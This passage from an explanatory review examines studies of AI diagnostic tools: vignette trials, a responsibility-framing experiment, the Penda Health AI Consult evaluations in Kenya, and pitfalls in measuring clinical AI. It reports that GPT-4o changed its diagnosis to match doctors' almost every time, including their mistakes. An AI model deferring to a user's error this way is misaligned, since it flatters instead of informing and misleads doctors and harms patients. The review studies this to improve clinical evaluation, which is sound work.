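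GPT-4o changed its diagnosis to match the doctor's almost every time, so its agreement gave the doctor no information about who was right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning kept most of its correct diagnoses, but also most of its wrong ones. An AI that rarely changes its answer is better suited to giving a separate opinion than to discussing the diagnosis with a doctor.

The simplest remedy is to run the AI on the case alone, in a separate conversation, and save its list before anyone enters the doctor's answers. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order when the model is easily swayed. The doctor need not see the AI's list until they have committed to a diagnosis, so both opinions can be independent. The AI that later writes the comparison table will still see both lists, and its criticism may favour the doctor's.

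If the AI has to be given the doctor's answers first, it helps to add that the doctor is unsure of them. In tests on three models, this recovered most of the correct diagnoses lost to a misleading list. Another safeguard is to run the AI repeatedly and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs. Averaged over all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the AI repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful suggestions.

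### Who should go first

Everett and colleagues found no clear overall advantage for either order. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher, but the confidence interval runs from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 higher. On actionable decisions, it scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). The evidence for that difference is weaker than the p-value implies, because the test treated every case as independent although each doctor completed three or four on average. The AI-first group was also slightly faster, at 631 seconds per case compared with 688, but this difference could be due to chance.

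The investigators suspect that seeing the AI's answer first pulls doctors' judgment towards it, an effect called anchoring. In this trial, anchoring would have raised doctors' scores, because the AI alone scored at least 12 points higher than doctors working without it. The trial therefore cannot show whether the doctors who saw the AI's answer first evaluated it or merely deferred to it. Anchoring would do harm in cases where the AI is less reliable than the doctor.

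A Chinese study used harder cases, on which the AI made many more mistakes. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature before it answers, on 82 cases of rare hormone disorders. Its main diagnosis was wrong in 35 of them. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then again after seeing PULSE's answer. Another six doctors (three junior specialists and three less experienced residents) had its answer from the start.

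The average accuracy of the five specialists was 35% before they saw the AI's answer, and between 48% and 56% afterwards. The doctors who had the AI from the start scored between 45% and 62%. The two workflows look similar on accuracy, but the published percentages also make it possible to work out how often each doctor was right when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

| Number of cases each doctor got right | Doctor first, then AI | AI from the start |
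|---|---|---|
| AI right (47 cases) | 37 to 43 | 27 to 41 |
| AI wrong (35 cases) | 0 to 3 | 3 to 14 |

The doctors who had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer followed it more closely. They accepted most of its correct diagnoses, but hardly ever got a case right when the AI was wrong. This is surprising, because forming an opinion first is supposed to protect a doctor's independence, and the people in Berger and colleagues' comparison mostly kept their first opinions. Perhaps the specialists found the cases too difficult to be confident in their own answers, or took the second round as a chance to correct themselves.

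The study cannot establish that the order caused the difference. The two groups had different doctors, with different amounts of experience, and the specialists who went first saw every case twice. Some of the 35 cases may also have been too hard for those five specialists, with or without AI. Still, forming a first impression does not seem to guarantee that a doctor stays independent of the AI. A hospital that adopts a doctor-first protocol should record doctors' first answers and check how often they abandon correct ones.

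### Dividing responsibility between doctor and AI

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports a Chinese experiment on whether telling doctors beforehand who is responsible changes how well they diagnose. The analysis covered 96 doctors, 24 in each of four randomly assigned groups. Each doctor diagnosed ten vignettes, five easy and five difficult, and rated their confidence. They then saw a diagnosis and an explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the doctor could revise their own and rate their confidence again.

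According to the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), the control group received no statement about responsibility. Doctors in the "full responsibility" group read that they alone were responsible for the final diagnosis and its consequences. Those in the "equal responsibility" group read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI. Whenever a doctor in the "dynamic responsibility" group disagreed with the AI, a reminder prompted the doctor to check and reconsider before deciding.

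| | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The doctors who got reminders diagnosed 12.5 percentage points more cases correctly than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling doctors that they alone were responsible made no measurable difference. Sharing responsibility equally may have reduced accuracy, though that result could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The four groups had been about equally accurate before they saw the AI's advice.

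The last column measures how well doctors' confidence matched their results, with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The gap probably reflects overconfidence, in which case the equal-responsibility group was about 88% confident on average but right only half the time. The dynamic group's gap of 0.040 is harder to believe if Liu and Wu calculated it case by case, as their definition suggests, because doctors would have had to be almost certain of every right answer and have almost no confidence in the wrong ones. The figure makes more sense as the difference between average confidence and average accuracy.

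Liu and Wu suggest that doctors who share responsibility with an AI may feel less responsible and check less carefully, but this is a guess, because they did not measure how responsible the doctors felt. The equal and dynamic groups both changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, at similar rates, yet one became less accurate than the controls and the other more accurate. Explaining this difference would require knowing how often the AI was right on these ten cases, which the paper does not report.

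The reminder also raised the issue of responsibility and prompted doctors to check their answer when checking was most useful. The prompt to check may account for the whole benefit. Adding a group that saw the same prompt without any mention of responsibility would test this. If the prompt alone works, a hospital could add it to its software without changing anyone's legal liability.

The conditions were also quite artificial. The session took about ten minutes, so doctors had less than a minute per case, compared with more than ten minutes in Everett and colleagues' trial. A prompt to slow down probably helps most when people are rushing. It may also lose its effect with repetition, as Liu and Wu acknowledge, and a doctor in a busy clinic could see such prompts all day. Researchers can learn whether doctors would keep reading them from live use of a language model in clinics, but not from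 ten vignettes.

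## AI alerts during the consultation: two evaluations at Penda Health

Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a language model in live consultations since February 2024. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training plus an internship and treat conditions from infant fevers to high blood pressure, often without a doctor to consult. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes for mistakes. Of two large evaluations, one found fewer errors with the tool and the other found no clear benefit to patients.

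### From a button to a background check

The first version of AI Consult ran only when the clinician pressed a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations from mid-2024 in which clinicians had pressed it. In 62% of them, the AI's advice led to no change in the notes. The advice was harmful in 115 cases (7.8%), and in 67 of those (58%) at least part of it appeared in the final notes. The tool removed or reduced a risk in only 118 (22%) of the 547 consultations where the clinician's first notes had raised a safety concern.

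Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, but this may overstate the difference. When the team re-examined the advice that reviewers had rated a major concern, most of it consisted of omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician can "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually requires a change.

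Penda replaced the button in January 2025. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the second version works. Whenever the clinician finishes an important field and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model. The fields are the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medications. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds:

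- Green appears as a tick and means the model found no problem.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change the record or leave it alone. Any change triggers a new check. Nobody else reviews the disagreement, so the clinician always makes the final decision. The AI's assessment is not independent, because the model reads the clinician's diagnosis first. In the vignette experiments, GPT-4o often agreed with a doctor's mistakes under those conditions.

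In one of Korom and colleagues' examples, a clinician diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis in a vomiting child aged two and a half. The child's blood test showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells, which are signs of anaemia, but the clinician had not mentioned them. After a red alert flagged the omission, the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. The alert did not flag the diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis, although the child's strep test was negative. In another example, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a toddler with uncomplicated diarrhoea and removed it after a red alert.

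### Deciding when to interrupt

Clinicians soon start ignoring a system that interrupts them too often, a problem known as alert fatigue. Late alerts are also of little use. Penda first tried running the model only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward.

Checking after every field solved that problem but could cause repeated red alerts. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while the clinician was typing, acknowledging it counted as leaving the current field. The model then checked the half-written note and produced another red alert because the note was incomplete. Testers noticed the loop, and engineers changed the trigger.

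Penda set the thresholds by defining each colour, with examples, in the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each record. At first, missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, and missing details in the patient's history were both red. The alerts about patient history were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed that threshold and kept missing vital signs red. It also stopped the model from recommending tests its clinics could not do. Penda later added the green tick because, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

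With the tool switched on, the first check of at least one field still came back red in 35% to 45% of visits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer interviewed for Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), says her team may see five or six patients an hour. At that pace, a clinician would get a red pop-up in about two visits an hour, which is a lot for an alert reserved for critical problems. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

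Penda's main measure of whether clinicians acted on alerts was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one field was still red at its last check. For comparison, the software also ran silently for clinicians without access to the tool. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts made little difference. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, and others got their alerts too late because responses were slow.

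Penda made the tool faster and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. It also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool and told clinicians how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the records

Korom and colleagues evaluated this rollout, which ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to receive the tool. The reported total is 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, but the two groups add up to 39,579 visits.

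A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits on a five-point scale. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about AI. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows the results from March onward, after the coaching had begun. The last two columns are calculated from the published effects.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI (95% confidence interval) | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
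|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 57% | 49% |

Random assignment and blinded raters make it unlikely that these differences are due to chance or to raters favouring the AI. The raters' agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only modestly better than chance, but random disagreement tends to make a real difference look smaller.

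It is less clear how much of the effect came from the AI itself. In February, before the coaching, diagnostic errors were only 6.4% lower with the tool and treatment errors 4.3% lower, and both differences could be due to chance. Clinicians without the tool received no comparable coaching, so the later results measure the combined effect of the alerts and a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Korom and colleagues acknowledge this by naming active deployment as one reason for the success.

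Treatment errors were more common when the alert colour was more serious. Raters found them in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. But 34% is a high error rate for visits that got a green tick. In the green visits with errors, the clinician and the AI agreed on a plan that a physician considered wrong, so no alert could have helped.

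During the study, the share of visits with a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians without it. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. That probably happened, but the clinicians probably also learned what to write in a note to avoid a red alert, which takes much less skill.

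Patients' own reports showed no clear difference. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better (p = 0.23). About 60% of patients gave no answer, so Korom and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

Staff also filed 12 patient safety reports, and the AI's advice had not created a new risk in any of them. Two of the patients died, one in each group, and the model had produced red alerts for both. The study design hid the alerts from clinicians in the group without AI. The patient in the AI group was an infant with low oxygen levels, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the software did not yet display them reliably.

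Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool can meaningfully reduce diagnostic and treatment errors in live care, but that larger studies need to test whether it improves patient outcomes. OpenAI, which employs several of the authors, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis.

### The 2026 trial: no clear change in treatment failure

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

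The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and lost touch with about 1% of them. Two physicians independently judged each reported event, and a third decided when they disagreed.

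Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio for failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 favours the AI. This estimate corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest. They also call it safe, but caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. In the AI group, 14 patients were hospitalised or died, compared with 17 in the control group, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

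### Why the crude and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The AI group had slightly more treatment failures, but the adjusted result favours the AI. The unadjusted odds ratio is (102/4,591) ÷ (94/4,560), or 1.08. The 23% decrease in treatment failures reported by Michigan Public is the adjusted figure.

The likely explanation is that the split between patients seen with and without the tool differed between clinics. At Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. The numbers were 90 and 585 at Pipeline, and 329 and 24 at Kawangware. The trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, and its report describes no balancing within each clinic, unlike the 2025 rollout. If treatment fails more often at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, that group could have a higher failure rate even if the tool helps.

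The following example uses the real numbers of patients at two clinics, but the failures are invented:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 16 of 401 (4.0%) | 33 of 1,088 (3.0%) |
| Pipeline | 9 of 585 (1.5%) | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Both clinics together | 25 of 986 (2.5%) | 34 of 1,178 (2.9%) |

At each clinic, the treatment failure rate is about a quarter lower with AI. In the combined figures it is higher with AI, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. This happens because 92% of the AI group attended the clinic where treatment fails more often, compared with 41% of the control group.

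Agweyu and colleagues' model includes a term for each clinic, so it mainly compares patients who attended the same one. It also includes a term for each clinician, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The adjusted estimate is more trustworthy than the crude one, since a clinic's usual failure rate has nothing to do with the AI. But the main tables do not give failures by clinic, so readers cannot check how much of the reversal is due to differences between clinics. A result that changes direction after adjustment also depends more heavily on the model being right.

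The estimates for individual clinics favoured the AI at 14 of the 16. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. There were only 196 failures across the 16 clinics and two groups, so most clinics had too few to show much on their own.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel, six Kenyan family physicians, also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%.

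The panel then judged whether each clinician's choice had been justified, and decided that 716 of the 1,000 had not. The counts in the trial's flow diagram show which choices these were:

| What the clinician did | Cases | Panel called the choice justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

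The panel's verdict depended almost entirely on whether the clinician had followed all of the AI's advice. That standard is understandable if nearly all the advice was good, but it is demanding. In more than two thirds of the choices the panel judged unjustified, the clinician had followed some of the advice. Those clinicians might have included one who corrected a dangerous prescription but skipped a suggested question about family history.

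Clinicians may also have had reasons they did not write down. The patient might have refused a test or been unable to pay for it, or the clinician might already have asked the question without recording the answer. In the embolism audit at Northwell, experts who could look at the scans usually agreed with the radiologists who had rejected the AI's flags. Penda's panel could not examine the patients, so its figure of 8% probably understates how often clinicians were right to overrule the AI. Even so, the panel rated most of the advice highly, so clinicians probably ignored a good deal of useful advice.

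### When better notes look like better care

Both evaluations found better records with AI and no clear difference in patient outcomes, so they agree more than their headlines suggest. In the 2026 trial, a panel rated 2,000 records and was more likely to agree that the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) were appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Agweyu and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the tool improved both documentation and care. The University of Birmingham, where several of them work, makes a stronger claim in the title of its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

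That conclusion assumes that the notes reflect the care equally well in both groups, but AI Consult changes the notes. Suppose two clinicians each listen to a child's chest, hear nothing wrong, and don't write it down. The one with the tool gets an alert that the note is missing a chest examination and adds the finding. A physician reading the two records will rate the second one higher, although both children received the same care.

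Several findings from 2025 suggest that changes in how clinicians wrote their notes account for part of the effect. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group had a median of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. The largest improvement was in history and examination, where writing more raises the score most. Treatment errors fell by 12.7% when physicians rated the records, but by about 20% when Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate them. They acknowledge that clinicians may have tailored their notes to the AI, which would earn them higher ratings from a similar model.

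The tool also affected prescribing, as well as making notes longer. The clinician who removed metronidazole spared a toddler an unnecessary drug, and raters in 2025 found fewer inappropriate medications in the AI group overall. In the 2026 trial, antibiotic spending was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model. That analysis was not planned in advance, but drug spending is less likely than raters' scores to improve just because the notes are better.

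The trial's other measures of specific decisions showed little sign of improvement. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% without it. Among patients with a fever, they made the right decision about antibiotics in 42% of cases, compared with 46% without the tool. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the fever groups were small. Still, if the tool had improved decisions as much as it improved the ratings, some of these measures should have improved too.

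*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether notes can mislead reviewers at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient before rating both versions of the plan, without being told which one the AI had influenced.

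The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that the AI had helped in 95% of cases. The physicians saw almost no improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also rated the plans, working only from the written notes and test results:

| Same 59 patients | Academic physicians, from the notes | Physicians who saw the patient |
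|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Revised plans with an error | 48% | 90% |
| Revised plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |
| Original plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |

The academics clearly preferred the AI-assisted plans, while the physicians who had met the patients did not. Much of the gap came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for which Abaluck and colleagues offer two explanations. The academics, who had more training, may have had a better grasp of the long-term risks, or the treating physicians may have known from talking to these patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to succeed. The 59 patients were not a random sample, because the investigators picked cases with serious errors or large changes between versions.

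Laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't depend on either group's opinion. With the AI's feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not identify significantly more patients who had any of the three conditions. This fits the treating physicians' view better than the academics'.

The Nigerian result shows that a blinded review of records can find a benefit that a physician in the same clinic cannot see. It does not show that Penda's improvement was limited to its records, because the Nigerian health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers and used a different tool. Penda could repeat the test by having a second clinician examine a random sample of patients from both groups.

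### Illnesses that get better anyway

Treatment failure has the opposite weakness, because it can miss real improvements in care. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or infection, and many colds and stomach upsets clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. In the 2025 study, raters found treatment errors in roughly half of all visits, but only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better. Most of these errors evidently did not affect whether the patient recovered within eight days.

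Failures were also so rare that the trial could detect only a large effect, as its co-author Bilal Mateen told Michigan Public. Even if the AI had prevented one failure in five, the trial would probably not have detected the difference.

Some conditions of the trial may also have made the tool look less effective than it was. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use it, whereas clinicians in the 2025 study had weekly coaching. Many of the control clinicians had probably been using the tool only days earlier, since Penda employs just over 100 clinical officers and the trial assigned them to groups afresh. If the tool teaches clinicians to avoid mistakes, as Korom and colleagues believe, some of them brought what they had learned into the control group.

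Patient satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether treatment was appropriate. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate medication (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinician who follows an alert and withholds an unnecessary antibiotic may therefore leave the patient less satisfied.

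A 14-day outcome can miss a serious condition, as Njeri's own example shows. She saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert suggested examining his heart because his pulse was fast, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. Njeri says the boy would have gone home without the alert. His cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, and a trial like Penda's would have counted the visit as a success. One case cannot show how often this happens. To find out, investigators would have to follow patients for months and check for specific conditions, for example by retesting children whose first blood test showed anaemia.

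## What the cases measured, and against what baseline

Penda's two evaluations reached different conclusions about the same tool, largely because one rated notes and the other followed patients. The seven cases as a whole differ at least as much in what they measured:

| Case | What triggers a review | Who decides | Baseline | Reference standard | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Reader and AI disagree; one centre also reviews every recall | A pair of readers | Two human readers, same old mammograms | Cancer diagnosed within 39 months | Sensitivity and specificity |
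| GEMINI and PRAIM | AI flags a woman whom a human reader or the whole human process cleared | Senior readers (GEMINI); the radiologist, then a consensus meeting (PRAIM) | Same women before the second look (GEMINI); women read without AI, not randomised (PRAIM) | Tests after recall | Cancers found, women recalled |
| MASAI | Top AI score adds a second reader; readers can refer cases to consensus | Radiologists | Randomised group with double reading | Tests after recall, plus interval cancers | Interval cancers |
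| CT rechecks | AI and the signed report differ | A reviewer or expert panel | The original report | The reviewers' judgment | Missed findings |
| Two hospital studies | Seniors check every draft (Beijing); no second review (American system) | The senior; the radiologist | The period before AI | The senior's report; none | Changed reports, overruled flags, time |
| Vignette trials | Every case, in the main trial | The same doctor | Doctors' first answers without AI | A marking scheme | Score out of 19 |
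| Penda Health | AI rates an entry yellow or red | The clinician | Randomised clinicians without the tool | Physicians' ratings of notes (2025) or of reported events (2026) | Errors in notes; treatment failure |

No two of the seven cases share both a baseline and a reference standard, so ranking them by benefit would be meaningless. Only the breast screening cases use mainly biopsies and follow-up as the reference standard. In the others, the standard depends at some point on someone's opinion.

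### Four baselines and their errors

An AI can look good or bad depending on the people it is compared with. Ciurescu and colleagues list 14 studies that measured mammography software by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random woman with cancer above a random woman without. Only three reported radiologists on the same scale:

| AI's AUC | Radiologists' AUC in the same study |
|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.81 |
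| 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 |

The software with the lowest score beat its radiologists, and one with a higher score lost badly to its own.

Historical decisions, such as the second readers' opinions in AIMS, are a convenient baseline because the patients' outcomes are already known. But those decisions helped determine the outcomes, which biases the comparison towards the human readers. People may also decide differently in a study than they did in the clinic. Arbitrating both arms afresh, as in AIMS, addresses this difference but not the bias.

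In the vignette trial, the baseline for the doctor-first group was each clinician's own earlier answer. This removes differences between clinicians, but any improvement from a second look alone is counted as an effect of the AI. A control group could take that second look with a colleague instead of the AI. Natali (2026) found that discussing a case with peers seemed to improve human performance more than AI did. If so, some of the gain from an AI-prompted review meeting may come from the meeting itself.

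Comparisons with the period before adoption also include the effects of everything else that changed. Both hospital studies had this problem because their mix of patients shifted as the AI was introduced. The timing of adoption can also mislead. Suppose a department misses an average of ten serious findings a year. Chance alone will move the count between about four and 16 in most years. If managers buy software after a year with 16 misses, they should expect about ten the next year, a fall of 38%, even if the software goes unused. A comparison group helps, such as the scans of other body parts in Beijing. So does introducing the AI at different hospitals on different dates, as the Houston stroke trial did.

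A randomised control group is the best protection against these errors, but it has weaknesses. Control clinicians may have used the tool before, as many at Penda probably had, and with few clinics or clinicians, the groups can end up unbalanced. The result also depends on what the control group gets. MASAI compared AI with double reading and reported a 29% gain in cancer detection. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a Korean study in which a single radiologist found 13.8% more cancers with AI than without. Because the baselines differ, these two figures don't show which software is better.

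PRAIM's control group came from the same sites and years, but the radiologists chose which examinations went into it. Ciurescu and colleagues pool PRAIM with four other non-randomised studies and get a 22% gain in detection (confidence interval 8% to 37%). Their three randomised or paired studies average 13%, with a far wider interval. They argue that confounding would produce this pattern, in which the weaker designs show a larger and more precise gain. That isn't very convincing, because MASAI, the only randomised trial of the eight, found a larger gain than the non-randomised average. But they are right to warn more generally that a narrow confidence interval does not remove bias.

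### When the staff know about the study

People may work differently when they know they are being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. It can shift a baseline in either direction. Suppose 11 cancers per 1,000 women are detectable, readers ordinarily find 8, and the AI finds half of the rest. The AI then adds 1.5 per 1,000. If the study makes readers more careful and they find 9.5, the same AI adds only 0.75. A similar effect may have occurred in GEMINI, where human detection rose during the study.

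The bias can also make the AI look better than it is. In *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) propose auditing transcripts of recorded consultations. They warn that speech and notes may shift towards whatever the auditors look for, and that reviewers who see an automated flag may anchor on it. They measured neither effect, but the longer notes at Penda are the kind of shift they describe.

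Randomisation doesn't remove the effect of being watched, because both groups know about the study. The trial gives a fair estimate of what AI adds for staff who are being watched. Investigators can check how far that differs from normal by extracting the same figures from routine records for the months before staff heard of the study and after it ends.

### Errors that nobody checks

Verification bias arises when investigators apply the reference standard to only some cases and the test results determine which ones. A review of disagreements does exactly this. In the invented example below, a clinician and an AI assess 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a disease:

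| | 50 with the disease | 950 without |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 34 | 10 |
| Only the clinician flags | 6 | 30 |
| Only the AI flags | 6 | 40 |
| Neither flags | 4 | 870 |

The hospital investigates the 82 disagreements, settles every one correctly, and assumes that the other 918 cases are right. It therefore counts 56 patients with the disease, including 44 whom both the clinician and the AI flagged and 12 it confirmed among the disagreements. The clinician flagged 50 of those 56, an apparent sensitivity of 89%. The clinician's true sensitivity is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

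The error is worse for the joint process. Four patients with the disease went home, so the true sensitivity is 92%, and ten healthy patients were diagnosed with it. The hospital's figures show no mistakes after the review, which puts sensitivity and specificity both at 100%. These figures look better when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake more often.

This is why the embolism audit at Northwell could report a sensitivity of 99.2% for its radiologists. Breast screening has the same problem, but only with missed cancers. Every recalled woman gets further tests, which expose false alarms, but a cancer that everyone missed can only be found later, and GEMINI and PRAIM still lack the follow-up needed to count those cases.

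GEMINI's main comparison is still valid. Routine reading found 106 cancers, and the second look brought the total to 117. Nobody knows how many cancers the 10,889 women had, so neither process has a known sensitivity. But both sensitivities have the same unknown denominator, which cancels out when one is divided by the other, so their ratio is 117/106, or 1.10, however many cancers were missed. A service can therefore learn from disagreements alone that a second look finds 10% more cancers, but not whether it raises sensitivity from 60% to 66% or from 90% to 99%.

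To estimate the hidden errors, a hospital has to check some agreements. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for AI systems that grade the output of other clinical AI, using a random sample of agreements reviewed by people who do not know the AI's verdict. If the invented hospital saw 100,000 patients, it would have 87,400 agreed negatives, including 400 missed cases. A 5% sample would mean rechecking 4,370 patients and finding about 20 misses. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 400, though with chance error the total could be from about 240 to 620. The hospital could then report a sensitivity of roughly 88% to 95% for its joint process, instead of 100%.

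Ciurescu and colleagues' own literature search had the same limit. Two procedures for screening titles and abstracts disagreed on 250 of 1,743 records, and checking those records revealed three eligible studies that the first procedure had missed. The check could not recover studies that both procedures had rejected.

### Why disagreement falls

A disagreement rate is a poor measure of accuracy because the same rate can occur with very different detection rates. In an example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, an AI misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms, so it disagrees with clinicians on 10 of 100 notes. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the AI has caught 45 of them (90%), but if only five are unsafe, it has caught none.

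When the rate falls, as it did in the American embolism study, the reason may be learning, deference, better software or easier patients. A hospital can tell these apart with three measurements, repeated every year:

| Reason for the fall | AI's accuracy on a fixed set of old cases | Clinicians' accuracy before they see the AI's answer | Share of the AI's errors that clinicians accept |
|---|---|---|---|
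| Clinicians learned | Same | Same or better | Same or lower |
| Clinicians defer | Same | Same or worse | Higher |
| AI improved | Better | Same | About the same |
| Patients are easier | Same | Better | About the same |

The patterns are only rough because several of these things can happen at once. The fixed set is the easiest to run, but it is also the most often forgotten. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend pairing it with a review of new cases, since software can perform as well as before on old scans but poorly on images from a new scanner. The last column also requires a blinded check of some cases in which the clinician accepted the AI's answer.

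### Whose judgment counts as the truth

All of these checks require someone to judge who was right. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit in which Misrai's group had an AI flag possible problems in the transcripts of 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists then used the same guidelines and transcripts to judge which flags were meaningful. They reached only slight to fair agreement, so the AI's measured accuracy depended on whose judgment served as the reference.

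"Slight" and "fair" usually describe kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. "Slight" covers values up to 0.20 and "fair" up to 0.40. When agreement is that low, an AI's measured performance can depend heavily on who judges it, as an invented example shows. Of 100 AI flags, one urologist calls 60 meaningful and another calls 30 meaningful. Both call the same 25 meaningful and the same 35 worthless, so they agree on 60% of the flags. Chance alone would produce 46% agreement (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7), so kappa is (0.60 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46), or 0.26. An investigator could honestly report the AI's positive predictive value as 60% using the first urologist's judgments, 30% using the second's, 25% if both must agree, or 65% if either is enough.

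The embolism audit at Northwell showed the same dependence, since its count of missed clots shrank once thoracic specialists became the reference.

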